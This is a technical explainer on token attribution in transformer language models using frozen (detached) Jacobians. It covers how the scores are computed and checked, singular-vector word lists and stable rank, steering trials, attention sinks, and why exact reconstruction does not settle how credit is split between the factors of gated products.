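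Temperature Scope scores each token by its effect on ‖y‖, the length of y. Lengthening y without changing its direction multiplies every logit by the same factor, which concentrates the probability on the top words. The gradient of ‖y‖ with respect to an embedding is (y/‖y‖)·J_i, which gives the direction in the table. Liu and colleagues show that, for a fixed direction of y, ranking tokens by their effect on this length is the same as ranking them by their effect on the entropy of the prediction. They recommend Temperature Scope for numerical forecasts, where the true next value is only one of many plausible ones.

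The final normalisation complicates this reading because it fixes the length of every vector before applying the learned gains. The length of y can therefore change only when the vector shifts toward channels with larger or smaller gains. If all the gains were equal, the ordinary Jacobian would give every token a Temperature Scope score of almost zero.

All three directions can also be used with the frozen Jacobian. Contributions along y/‖y‖ then add up to ‖y‖, so they divide the length of the output vector among the tokens. Contributions along u_1 are harder to interpret, because an eigenvector has no natural sign and reversing it flips the sign of every score. The derivation from the KL divergence doesn't apply to the frozen Jacobian, because it requires the real model's derivatives.

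### The computation step by step

Nobody needs the full matrices to get contributions and sensitivities for one target. In a library such as PyTorch, the procedure is as follows:

1. Look up the token embeddings and ask the library to track derivatives with respect to them, but not with respect to the model's parameters.
2. In every normalisation step, detach the denominator.
3. In every attention head, detach the queries and keys, but not the values.
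4. In every feed-forward block, detach the gate Swish(Wx).
5. Run the forward pass, compute w·y at the chosen position, and run one backward pass from that number.

Detaching the queries and keys is enough to freeze the attention pattern, because the softmax has no other inputs that depend on the text. This also avoids having to alter the attention function. Skipping steps 2 to 4 gives the ordinary gradient, which is all Jacobian Scopes requires.

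The backward pass starts with w and multiplies it by each layer's frozen matrix, from the last layer to the first. It carries one vector per position without forming the full J_i^+. At the embeddings, it returns g_i for every token at once. Multiplying g_i by x_i channel by channel gives the channel contributions, and their sum is the token's contribution. The length of g_i is the token's sensitivity.

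Other work uses the same operations with small variations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes relevance patching, which scores a model's internal components. In the backward pass, this method freezes the denominators and attention weights as above, but for Swish it freezes only the sigmoid. In a SwiGLU block, freezing only the sigmoid would make the contributions add up to too much.

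Arras and colleagues implement one remedy by replacing a product ab with ½ab plus a detached copy of ½ab. The value stays the same but the gradient is halved, so each factor receives half the score. A hidden unit with an output of 1.76 would then pass 0.88 back through the gate and 0.88 through the other factor, whereas Golden's rule passes all 1.76 through the other factor. The total is the same under both rules, but the tokens can receive different shares.

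Because the frozen model is linear, one can compute the vector J_i^+ x_i by running the model forward without biases, using the recorded values and setting every embedding except x_i to zero. This takes one run per token, but the result can be used for any number of targets.

Computing the full matrices requires a separate backward pass with each output channel as the target. Each pass yields one row of every token's matrix, so Llama 3.2 3B needs 3,072 passes, regardless of prompt length.

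Lanczos iteration is an alternative that takes less computation when only the leading singular vectors of a matrix are needed. These are the input directions the matrix stretches most and the output directions it maps them to. The method repeatedly multiplies a random starting vector by J_i^+ and then by its transpose, which amplifies the most-stretched directions relative to the others. It keeps the successive results perpendicular to one another and finds the leading singular vectors from a much smaller matrix. It needs only products of J_i^+ and its transpose with vectors, so J_i^+ never has to be stored in memory.

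### Time and memory

A backward pass for one target takes about as much computation as running the model. Liu and colleagues report 0.027 seconds for the backward pass and 0.069 seconds for the forward pass on a short translation prompt, using an NVIDIA RTX A4000 workstation graphics card. They attribute the short backward time to computing derivatives only for the embeddings. Fisher Scope needs no further passes through the network, because F depends only on the unembedding matrix and the predicted probabilities.

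Arras and colleagues timed two ways of computing scores for AttnLRP, a variant of LRP that doesn't freeze the attention weights. Getting the scores from modified gradients was faster than using a library that computes them explicitly at each layer. It was 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on Llama 3.2 1B, and almost twice as fast on BERT, an older text model.

Computing full matrices takes much longer. Golden reports about 10 seconds for eight tokens with Llama 3.2 3B in single precision, on a card with 24 GB of memory. That is roughly 3 milliseconds for each of the 3,072 passes, which suggests that many of them run as a batch. For Qwen 3 14B, Golden reports 20 seconds in double precision on a 40 GB card. This figure is hard to interpret because 14 billion parameters at eight bytes each take up 112 GB, far more than the card holds.

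Memory also limits the length of the prompt. The eight matrices for the Marin prompt take up about 300 MB in single precision, and the matrices alone would take up 15 GB for a 400-token prompt. Using Lanczos iteration on Gemma 3 4B, Golden computed the top 16 singular vectors per token for prompts of up to 100 tokens. On an 80 GB card, the method handled more than 400 tokens when it computed only the top vector per token. The leading vectors only approximate the output, so this approach loses the exactness that distinguishes the frozen Jacobian.

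### Checking the result

Detaching a value doesn't change it, so the modified model should produce the same output as the original. If the outputs differ, the replacement code for some layer computes something different from the original code. Comparing outputs can't reveal a missing detach, because that affects only the gradient.

Summing the contributions can reveal a mistake, as in Golden's reconstruction test. For a single target, one backward pass is enough to compare the sum with w·y. Trying several random directions for w makes the test stronger, since a mistake might have little effect on one target.

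If the model has biases, the sum of the token contributions will differ from w·y by the constant w·c. Setting all biases to zero, as Arras and colleagues do, removes this difference but changes the model under test. One can instead compute the gradient for each bias vector in the same backward pass and multiply it by the bias. These products and the token contributions should sum to exactly w·y.

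Low numerical precision can make a correct implementation look wrong, especially when large scores of opposite sign nearly cancel. If two tokens contribute 200 and −190, an error of 0.1% in each can shift their sum of 10 by almost 4%. Running the sum check in double precision on a short prompt is therefore safer. Precision seems to matter much less for ranking tokens. Arras and colleagues found that it had almost no effect on their accuracy measures.

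Most code for these methods is specific to one model family, so the checks are worth repeating for each new model. Lee and Millan Arias (2025) note in *Always Keep Your Promises* that a leading LRP library needs a patched copy of every architecture it supports. They instead attach rules to 47 basic operations, such as addition and multiplication, and these covered 99.92% of the operations in 15 models.

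Their work also shows that scores can have the correct sum without coming from the frozen Jacobian. For an addition, they describe a rule that divides the score in proportion to the absolute sizes of the two numbers. If 3 and −1 are added to give 2, the frozen Jacobian assigns them scores of 3 and −1, while this rule assigns them 1.5 and 0.5. Both pairs add up to 2, but only the first shows that the −1 lowered the total.

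## What do the singular vectors of a token's matrix show?

A contribution score keeps only one number from a token's matrix. To see more of what the matrix does, Golden uses the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of simple components:

J_i^+ = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

The right singular vectors v_k are perpendicular directions of length 1 in the input space. The left singular vectors u_k are the same kind of directions in the output space. The singular values σ_k are never negative, and they run from largest to smallest. Multiplying by the token's embedding gives

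J_i^+ x_i = σ_1 (v_1·x_i) u_1 + σ_2 (v_2·x_i) u_2 + …

Each component takes the part of the embedding that lies along v_k, scales it by σ_k and adds that amount of u_k to the output.

### Turning the vectors into words

A right singular vector has the same channels as the token embeddings, so Golden lists the vocabulary words whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to it. A left singular vector has the same channels as y, so Golden multiplies it by the unembedding matrix and lists the words with the highest logits.

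For the Marin prompt in Llama 3.2 3B, the left vectors decode to plausible next words, such as "most" and "first". The right vectors decode to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", and to some words with no clear link to the prompt. In the image denoisers that Mohan and colleagues studied, the left and right vectors nearly coincided because the input and output were both images. They differ in a language model because the right vectors relate to words already in the prompt and the left vectors to words that could follow.

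Reversing the signs of both u_k and v_k leaves the matrix unchanged but reverses the word list for u_k, so interpreting the list requires the sign of v_k·x_i. The component promotes the words at the top of the list if v_k·x_i is positive and suppresses them if it is negative.

Golden also decoded the matrices that lead from the embeddings to the output of each layer. The lists from early layers are unintelligible. In the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, layer 14 yields fragments of computer code such as "LineStyle", but by layer 18 the lists include "bridge", "San" and "Oakland". In Qwen 3 14B, bridge words are clear by layer 25, and the predicted word "only" becomes prominent later. Golden's preprint also prints what appear to be the same rows under the name of the smaller Qwen 3 8B, so it is unclear which model they describe. In the 28-layer Llama 3.2 3B, the top vectors start to turn toward their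 final directions at layer 11, and a readable candidate, "only", appears at layer 19.

The unembedding matrix is fitted to the last layer's output, so unreadable token lists from early layers may mean only that those layers represent the same content in different directions.

Readable lists don't always match the model's prediction either. Gemma 3 4B continues the Marin prompt with "Golden", but at layer 31, near the end of the model, "most", "only" and "one" rank above "Golden" in the first token's leading component. Some lists also need a lot of interpretation. *Golden* describes one late group in Qwen, consisting of "Kuwait", "Nile", "Edmonton", "Saskatchewan" and "Tulsa", as places with notable bridges.

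### How close the matrices are to rank 1

How many components matter depends partly on how fast the singular values fall. Golden measures this by the stable rank,

R = (σ_1² + σ_2² + …) / σ_1².

A matrix whose n non-zero singular values are all equal has a stable rank of n. A matrix with singular values of 10 and 1 has a stable rank of (10² + 1²)/10² = 1.01, close to the value of 1 for a matrix with only one non-zero singular value.

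Golden computed stable ranks for 100 short phrases, such as "Will break" and "The old man", in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 4B. The stable rank of the first token's matrix averaged 1.06 in Llama and 1.01 in Qwen. At a stable rank of 1.06, the second singular value is at most about a quarter of the first, and at 1.01 it is at most a tenth. The two averages may not be comparable, because the first token is the beginning-of-text marker in Llama and the first word of the phrase in Qwen. For later tokens, Qwen's stable ranks were higher than Llama's.

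The ordinary Jacobian shows a similar narrowing. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed each layer's Jacobian at the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages and multiplied the Jacobians together across layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 channels, the product had an effective rank of 6.7. The same calculation on OLMo 3 7B gave about 326 before any training and about 42 afterwards, so depth alone doesn't explain the narrowing.

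Effective rank and stable rank can differ a lot for the same matrix. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the shares σ_k²/Σσ², and it responds more strongly than stable rank to a long tail of small values. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 3,071 of 0.1 has a stable rank of 1.3 and an effective rank of about 11. An effective rank of 6.7 is therefore compatible with Golden's stable ranks near 1.

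Fernando and Guitchounts regard the agreement with Golden as strong evidence that the narrowing is real. However, they ran each layer on a single token, so each attention softmax had only one score and always gave 1. The attention weights couldn't vary, and freezing them would have changed nothing. Their result therefore supports the narrowing along one token's own path, but doesn't show what happens when tokens attend to each other.

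### What the word lists are evidence of

Golden also compared the decoded left vectors of the two models and sorted the 100 phrases by the patterns they showed.

| Pattern | Example | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| The first component in both models lists common continuations | "To see": "the", "a", "what" | 21 |
| Llama's later components are more abstract than Qwen's | "Will break": "confidentiality" in Llama, "neck" in Qwen | 14 |
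| Qwen's later components contain words from other languages | "The broken": Chinese words for "vase" and "window" | 38 |
| Qwen's later components contain word fragments | "While walking": "ection", "ing" | 33 |

The counts add up to 106, so some phrases show more than one pattern. The counts also depend on a reader's judgement of short word lists. Three of the four patterns concern the second and third components, which make up little of the matrix wherever the stable rank is close to 1. Golden interprets the Chinese words as a sign that Qwen uses concepts shared across languages, but components this small are weak evidence for that.

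A coherent word list may have nothing to do with the prompt. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) applies the SVD to the unembedding matrix alone and decodes its singular vectors into words without running the model on any text. A left vector of J_i^+ that lies along one of those directions will produce the same list for every prompt. This could explain Qwen's word fragments, which recur across many phrases. It is a poor explanation for "Sonoma", the county next to Marin, which appears in Gemma's lists for the Marin prompt. Decoding the matrices of unrelated prompts in the same way would help show which lists depend on the prompt.

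### A large singular value may contribute almost nothing

Like the sensitivity score, the singular values and the word lists leave out the token's own embedding. A component with a large σ_k adds little to the output if x_i is nearly perpendicular to v_k. Suppose a matrix has two components:

| Component | σ | v·x | Amount added along u |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 1 |

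The stable rank is 1.01, which equals Qwen's average for the first token. But the second component contributes ten times as much to the output as the first, so decoding only u_1 would give words that barely affect the prediction.

Golden infers from the low rank that a few singular vectors can approximate the entire forward computation. This holds for a typical input, but the only input that matters for a token's matrix is that token's own embedding. In the example, dropping the second component would lose almost the whole output.

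Near-perpendicular vectors are common in 3,072 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. One of Golden's right vectors that decodes to "bridge" is closer to the embedding of "bridge" than to almost any other, which is somewhat reassuring. But the list of decoded words gives only the order of the cosines, and even the nearest word can have a small cosine with the vector.

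There is a simple remedy. The contribution of component k to the target is

σ_k (v_k·x_i)(w·u_k),

and these numbers add up to the token's contribution score. Ranking components by their absolute size picks out the ones that affect the chosen word. The calculation also settles the problem of signs, because reversing u_k and v_k together leaves the product unchanged.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* gives a related two-dimensional example for averaged Jacobians, in which the direction with the only non-zero singular value accounts for an arbitrarily small share of the variance in the model's activations. Swapping the variances along the two directions raises that share to almost 100% without changing the Jacobians. Singular values therefore describe how strongly a map would respond to a direction, and how much the model uses that direction has to be measured separately.

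### Low rank at one prompt and low rank in general

Golden concludes in the abstract that language models "operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces". The measurements support this only for individual prompts, since each prompt has its own matrices. A model could have a rank-1 matrix for every prompt and still use thousands of directions overall, if the direction changed from prompt to prompt.

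An average of matrices can have a higher stable rank than any of them. For example, the diagonal matrices with entries (10, 1) and (1, 10) each have a stable rank of 1.01, but their average has entries (5.5, 5.5) and a stable rank of 2. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* proves more generally that if many matrices share the same steeply falling singular values, with those values assigned to directions at random, the singular values of their average all converge to a single number.

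In real models, the directions are somewhere between fixed and random. The same paper computed 768 ordinary Jacobians in each of four models, from the middle layer to the last, on texts that ranged from Python code to recipes. The singular values and vectors of the average matrix differed visibly from those of the individual matrices. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) divides the directions of an averaged Jacobian of Gemma 2 2B into a "live" and a "quiet" group, and tries between 768 and 1,792 live directions out of 2,304. These cut-offs are settings the researchers chose to test, not estimates of rank. Still, such a split would make little sense if only a handful of directions mattered across prompts.

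There is also evidence that layers and tokens share singular vectors. *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng et al., 2025) tested whether the leading singular vectors of one layer's Jacobian also fitted the Jacobian of another layer or token. They often did in more than 30 trained models, but untrained models showed no such match between layers. Models with more overlap also did better on benchmarks. Each comparison was within one prompt, so the results don't establish that different prompts share directions.

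*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports that a few singular values dominate each sampled layer Jacobian in Gemma 2 2B, and that the singular value profiles look similar across samples. Matrices with similar profiles can still have different singular vectors, as the two small matrices show.

A claim about the whole model requires data from many texts. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) arranges logits in a table, with about 10,000 beginnings of texts as rows and about 10,000 continuations, each with its likely next tokens, as columns. If the table has low rank, a few numbers per beginning are enough to reproduce the model's logits for all the continuations. The rank of J_i^+ at any one prompt neither implies that the table has low rank nor follows from it.

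### The steering trials

Golden's other evidence for the word lists comes from steering, which means altering a model's internal activations to change what it writes. Golden took the phrase "The Golden Gate", which the models continue with "Bridge", and computed its frozen Jacobian up to an intermediate layer L. The next step was to apply this matrix to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt and blend the result into that prompt's own activation f_L:

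λ f_L(x_new) + (1 − λ) J_L^+(x_steer) x_new.

The remaining layers then ran as usual. Golden presents one example from each of three models as pilot results. Qwen 3 8B completed "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Llama 3.1 8B wrote about a trip to Arizona that included a plan to hike the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" in the Grand Canyon. Gemma 3 12B wrote about going to New York to see a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge".

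According to Golden, this success "provides validation that the detached Jacobian captures actual semantic representations". The low rank of the matrices weakens that argument. If a matrix has only one component, applying it to a new embedding gives

J_L^+ x_new = σ (v·x_new) u.

The new prompt determines only how far the activation moves along u, and whether it moves forward or backward. This is close to adding a fixed vector, which is an established way of steering a model. The frozen terms of the steering phrase add up to its activation at layer L, so when each matrix has one component, that activation is a combination of the same vectors u. One would expect an activation produced by "The Golden Gate" to make a model write about the bridge, with or without a Jacobian.

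The argument doesn't depend on low rank for Llama's beginning-of-text marker, because the marker has the same embedding in both prompts. If each matrix acts on the token at the same position, the marker's term is identical to its term in the steering phrase. This term may also be large, because the first token's matrix tends to be the largest.

The approximation is rougher at intermediate layers, because Golden finds that the stable rank falls with depth, so it is higher there than at the output. With two or three strong components, the new prompt could affect the mixture of directions as well as the amount. One could test whether this matters by replacing J_L^+ x_new with a fixed vector of the same length and comparing the results over many prompts. If the fixed vector steered equally well, the trials would provide evidence for the content of u but little evidence about v or the matrix as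 a whole.

*Local Linearity of LLMs* uses Jacobians for steering differently. Its controller needs the ordinary Jacobian because it uses each layer's Jacobian to predict how a change at that layer will affect the next, and plans its changes from those predictions.

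## Why do the first token and a few channels dominate the scores?

Several attribution methods give large values to the first token of the prompt, even when it is only a beginning-of-text marker. Golden computed singular values for two sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. The first token's matrix always had the largest singular values, whether that token was the marker, as in Llama, or an ordinary word, as in Qwen.

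Arras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the five sentences where Llama 3.2 1B most strongly preferred one verb form over the other. ALTI-Logit, which freezes attention and normalisation, gave high scores to the verb's subject but also to the marker. AttnLRP, which doesn't freeze the attention weights, produced scores that were more concentrated on the subject.

Liu and colleagues found raised Temperature Scope scores for the earliest tokens in a random-walk sequence of numbers. The effect was stronger with Integrated Gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from all-zero embeddings to the real ones. Near the zero end of the path, the scores were overwhelmingly concentrated on early positions. Averaging obscured "Columbia", which the plain sensitivity score had picked out, so early tokens don't always dominate the plain score.

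These methods measure different things, but Liu and colleagues blame a property of the model that could affect them all, the attention sink.

### How the first token becomes a sink

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head can't give every token a weight of zero. It can get nearly the same result by putting most of the weight on a token with a short value vector. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts how researchers discovered sinks while working on ways to process long streams of text efficiently. Predictions became far worse once the first few tokens dropped out of the model's cache, and keeping four of them solved the problem.

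*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the mechanism in Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1, and each attention block applies the same matrix to it in every prompt. In the early layers, these matrices turn its vector toward a direction that one or two feed-forward blocks amplify enormously. A few channels then reach extreme values, known as massive activations. In seven models, over 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced them when placed first, but rarely did in other positions. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction.

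The next normalisation divides the vector by its root mean square, which is now very large. This leaves all but the extreme channels close to zero, so almost any first token ends up as nearly the same vector. Its keys are also nearly constant, and in many heads they match the queries from later positions better than other keys do.

Sinks can also form without massive activations. When Sun and colleagues trained a model with an extra normalisation after each block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but sinks remained almost as common (44.7% by their measure, down from 46.0%).

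Golden attributes the first token's large singular values to positional encoding that has become entangled with meaning, but the encoding is an unlikely cause. Rotary positions affect only the attention weights, and the first token's weight on itself is 1 regardless of the rotation. Its position matters because, unlike other tokens, it has nothing earlier to attend to. The encoding can still influence how strongly later tokens attend to it. A direct test would compare singular values in two models that differ only in whether attention sinks form.

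### What a sink adds to the frozen sum

Suppose a head at the final position gives the marker an attention weight of 0.9. The marker's frozen matrix for that head then includes a factor of 0.9, while all the other tokens share the remaining 0.1. This alone could make the marker's singular values large, since they don't depend on its embedding.

The massive activation may also explain why Golden found stable ranks so close to 1 for first tokens. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the activation in Llama 3.2 1B mainly to a single hidden unit in the second layer's feed-forward block. With its gate frozen, one hidden unit is a rank-1 matrix, and the next normalisation shrinks almost everything else. In the middle layers, anything later tokens receive from the first position would therefore pass through a nearly rank-1 map.

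The marker's contribution also depends on its value vectors. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) finds that a sink's value vector is typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head. If the usual length is 1 and the marker's value vector is a fifth of that, an attention weight of 0.9 gives the marker a term of length 0.18, compared with at most about 0.1 for all the other tokens together. The marker can therefore dominate the head's output even though that output is small.

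Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, compare each token's term with the combined output of all the heads in a layer. By this measure, the first token contributes very little in Llama 3.1 8B, and its attention weight explains only 8% of the variation in its contribution. However, *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an attention sink with a long value vector can dominate the attention output at many positions. Small terms from many heads and layers can also add up, which may be why ALTI-Logit scores the first token highly.

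Even the small terms affect the model's predictions. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's value vectors tend to point away from those of other tokens, and that shrinking the first token's vectors toward zero steadily worsened the predictions.

Part of the marker's contribution is a constant offset. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) notes that causal masking makes a fixed first token's hidden states independent of the text that follows. Each head therefore has one vector for the marker, b = W_O W_V n, where n is the marker's normalised state. When a later position gives the marker attention weight p, the head adds p·b at that position. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes the sink's term as a shared bias added to the output at every token.

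The marker's term in the frozen sum collects these vectors after the later layers have transformed them. The vectors contain no information about the prompt, but their weights depend on it. If p is 0.9 in one prompt and 0.6 in another, the head's term for the marker shrinks by a third because of the other tokens.

In Qwen, the first word gets the offset. Much of the score for "The" in the Marin prompt would probably go to any other word in that position, although layers before the massive activation can still pass on information about the word itself.

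A sink also lowers other tokens' attention weights, and its own score doesn't include this effect, so the marker can matter even when its score is near zero. Suppose the softmax exponentials in a head are 9 for the marker, 0.3 for "bridge" and 0.7 for all other tokens combined. "Bridge" then has a weight of 0.03, but without the marker it would have 0.3. In the frozen sum, this tenfold reduction appears as a smaller matrix for "bridge". Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that such rescaling is the main function of sinks, and that their direct contributions are much smaller than those of other tokens.

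Some newer models rely less on sinks. Qwen3-Next multiplies the attention output by a gate, so a head can output almost nothing without a sink. Qiu and colleagues found that its sinks were weaker and its largest activation was 38.5, compared with over 1,000 in Qwen3-235B. OpenAI's GPT-OSS uses learned sinks in place of real tokens. First-token scores should be less of a problem in both models, although freezing Qwen3-Next also requires detaching the attention gate.

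### Remedies and what they hide

Using the difference between two logits as the target cancels anything the first token adds equally to both, but not an offset that favours one of the two words. Arras and colleagues used such a target, and ALTI-Logit still gave the marker a high score. The difference also hides evidence that supports both words equally.

Another option is to subtract the scores for a matched prompt, such as "The bridge out of Oakland is the". The numbers below are invented, and each place name is assumed to be a single token.

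| Contribution to the logit of "most" | Marin prompt | Oakland prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 6.0 | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| "bridge" | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| "Marin" or "Oakland" | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Other words | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Total | 10.0 | 8.5 | 1.5 |

Subtraction removes most of the marker's offset, and the differences still add up to the change in the logit. The marker has the same hidden states in both prompts, so its remaining 0.3 must come from weights and gates that changed with the place name. The same applies to the 0.2 from the unchanged words. Subtraction also nearly cancels the score for "bridge", even though "bridge" contributes about 2 to each logit. The differences explain why the logit is higher for Marin than for Oakland, and a different comparison prompt would give a different explanation.

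One can also report the first token separately. Cunningham and Muça Cirone do something similar when they test scores by removing tokens. They keep the sinks in place because removing them does disproportionate damage and would distort the comparison. In a frozen sum, listing the first token separately keeps the total exact, but converting the other scores to percentages of the remainder would be misleading. If the first token contributes 9 out of a logit of 10, a word that contributes 0.5 accounts for 5% of the logit but 50% of the remainder.

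Separating the first token leaves sinks at other positions. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* also finds them at punctuation marks and at words such as "the", "is" and "of", all of which appear in the Marin prompt. These later sinks may be more than offsets. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes two rival accounts of a sink, as an empty default or as a place to store information for later use. Unlike the first token, which can't store anything about the text after it, a later sink can store information about the text before it.

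Reporting the marker separately and keeping all scores on their original scale loses the least information, because readers can still see the whole sum. A matched prompt is more useful when the question is about one word.

### Channel scores depend on the axes

Golden also finds that, for the Marin prompt in Llama 3.2 3B, a few channels have much longer columns in the frozen matrices than the rest. Unlike the dominance of a token, this pattern can depend on the choice of coordinates.

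Rotating a vector doesn't change its root mean square, and one can multiply RMSNorm's learned gains into the next weight matrix. One could therefore rotate every vector in the residual stream and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's output for any prompt. Qiu and colleagues mention that some methods for running models at low precision use a related operation, the Hadamard transform, to spread extreme values over many channels.

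A token with the embedding (1, 1) and the gradient (1, −1) shows what a 45-degree rotation does to the scores:

| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Gradient | (1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |
| Channel scores | 1 and −1 | 0 and 0 |
| Token score | 0 | 0 |

Two channels seem to have strong opposite effects on the original axes, but neither contributes anything on the rotated axes. The token score is the same on both sets of axes because a dot product depends only on the two vectors' lengths and the angle between them. The sensitivity score, which is the gradient's length, also stays at 1.41.

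Some token-level scores also change with the axes. The Input × Gradient baseline that Liu and colleagues used scores each token by the length of its vector of channel products. In this example, that length falls from 1.41 to 0.

### When a single channel is meaningful

A channel can still be worth studying if the trained weights treat it differently from the others. Mao and colleagues found such a channel in each of six models. In Llama 3.2 1B it is channel 894 of the input to the second layer's feed-forward block. In one example its value was 8.8 at the first position, while every other channel there was below 2 in absolute value. When they gave the block random vectors, moving the largest value into channel 894 produced massive activations, but moving it into channel 0 or 1742 did not.

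They also overwrote this channel for the first token of ten ordinary sentences. The first token's average share of attention in the next layer fell from 0.89 to about 0.46, but only when they set the channel to −7.5 or lower. At zero, the share stayed near 0.89. A large value in this channel can therefore trigger massive activations, but removing that value doesn't eliminate the sink. The drop to 0.46 is larger than it looks, because even uniform attention would give the first token of a ten-token sentence an average share of 0.29. The earliest positions can attend to only a few tokens, which raises the first token's average.

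An important channel can also have a very small score. Qiu and colleagues describe channels that are unusually large for almost every token. In one of their models, the normalisation gain for such a channel was as low as 0.004, while most gains were close to 1. Suppose one channel has the value 100 and 99 others have the value 1. The root mean square is about 10, so normalisation reduces each of the others to about 0.1. Without the large channel, they would have stayed near 1. Normalisation reduces the large channel to about 10, and a gain of 0.004 then reduces it to about 0.04. The denominator is fixed in the frozen model, so the large channel's score reflects that 0.04 but not its tenfold effect on the other channels.

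## Does exact reconstruction show that the attribution is right?

Golden's matrices reproduce the output vector y with a relative error below 10^−13, but many other matrices would do the same, including some that carry no information about how the model works. For the Marin prompt, we could set the matrix of the beginning-of-text marker to y x_0ᵀ/‖x_0‖² and every other matrix to zero. Multiplying the marker's matrix by x_0 gives y exactly, so the marker receives the whole logit. The same construction could give the whole logit to "Marin" or any other token.

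Exact reconstruction is a weak condition because the matrices are so large. Placed side by side, the eight matrices have 24,576 entries in each row, and reproducing the corresponding output channel imposes only one equation on those entries, which leaves 24,575 dimensions free.

The frozen Jacobian's matrices come from the model's own weights, attention patterns and gates, so it isn't arbitrary in this way. But a choice remains wherever the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. An attention layer multiplies attention weights by values, and a SwiGLU block multiplies Swish(Wx) by Zx.

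### One product, many exact attributions

Let y = ab, with a = 2 and b = 3. If we freeze b, the function becomes 3a, and slope times input assigns 6 to a and 0 to b. If we freeze a instead, b gets the 6. We could also split the output equally, or use the ordinary gradient for both factors.

| Treatment | Score of a | Score of b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze b | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Freeze a | 0 | 6 | 6 |
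| Equal split | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Gradient × input | 6 | 6 | 12 |

All but gradient × input reconstruct y exactly. So does any other split of the form 6t and 6(1 − t).

Gradient × input sums to twice the output for any product of two factors, and the error grows with depth. Suppose each of three successive layers multiplies two linear functions of the previous layer's output. Doubling the input then multiplies the final output by 2^8, so the scores sum to eight times the output.

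Setting a to zero lowers y by 6, and so does setting b to zero. These effects sum to 12, so scores that must add up to 6 can't match both. Exact reconstruction therefore fixes the total but not how it is divided between a and b. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) treat every decomposition with the right total as a candidate, but call one faithful only if it also approximates the original function's behaviour as closely as possible.

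### Credit in a gated layer

One hidden unit of a SwiGLU block computes Swish(a)·b, where a is an entry of Wx and b is the matching entry of Zx. With a = 2 and b = 1, its output is 1.76. Suppose attention has already brought information from "bridge" and "Marin" to the final position, where "bridge" supplies all of a and "Marin" supplies all of b. Then "bridge" opens the gate, and "Marin" provides the content that passes through it.

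| Treatment | Score of "bridge" | Score of "Marin" |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze Swish(a), as Golden does | 0 | 1.76 |
| Freeze b and the sigmoid | 1.76 | 0 |
| Freeze the sigmoid and split ab equally | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Under Golden's rule, "bridge" gets no credit in this unit, even though the output would be zero without it. Freezing only the sigmoid still leaves open how to divide credit for the product ab between a and b.

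Most tokens probably contribute to both inputs, so they lose only part of their credit. If "bridge" supplied 90% of a and 10% of b, its score would be 0.18 with Swish(a) frozen and 1.59 with b and the sigmoid frozen. The choice of what to freeze doesn't affect token scores when both inputs come from a single token. This is always the case at the beginning-of-text marker, which has no earlier tokens to attend to.

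Golden could have kept Wx linear instead of Zx. The two matrices for the whole block are

D diag(Swish(Wx̂)) Z and D diag(sigmoid(Wx̂) ⊗ Zx̂) W,

and both give the block's exact output when multiplied by x̂. One can even choose separately for every hidden unit. Llama 3.2 3B has 8,192 of these in each of its 28 layers, which allows 2^229,376 combinations before we consider any partial splits.

The word "gate" makes Golden's choice seem more natural than it is. An ordinary gate lets through a fraction of what arrives, as the sigmoid does, but Swish(a) has no upper limit and is almost equal to a when a is large and positive (Swish(5) is 4.97). So when both inputs are large and positive, the unit's output is close to their product. Swapping the unit's rows in W and Z would then barely change its output but would exchange the scores of "bridge" and "Marin".

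### LRP gives everything to the signal

Researchers working on layer-wise relevance propagation have proposed competing rules for dividing a product's score between its factors. Arras and colleagues describe one called "signal-take-all", which treats one factor as the gate and the other as the signal, and passes the whole score back to the signal. In attention, the gate is the attention weight and the signal is an entry of the value vector. Detaching the gate, which is the same operation as freezing it, implements this rule.

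The rule comes from earlier work on LSTMs, recurrent networks that also multiply signals by gates. Ali and colleagues apply it to transformers, citing its theoretical and empirical support for LSTMs. Their own argument is mainly that gradient × input breaks conservation in attention. This rules out the last row of the product table, but it gives no reason to prefer freezing to an equal split, which also conserves the total.

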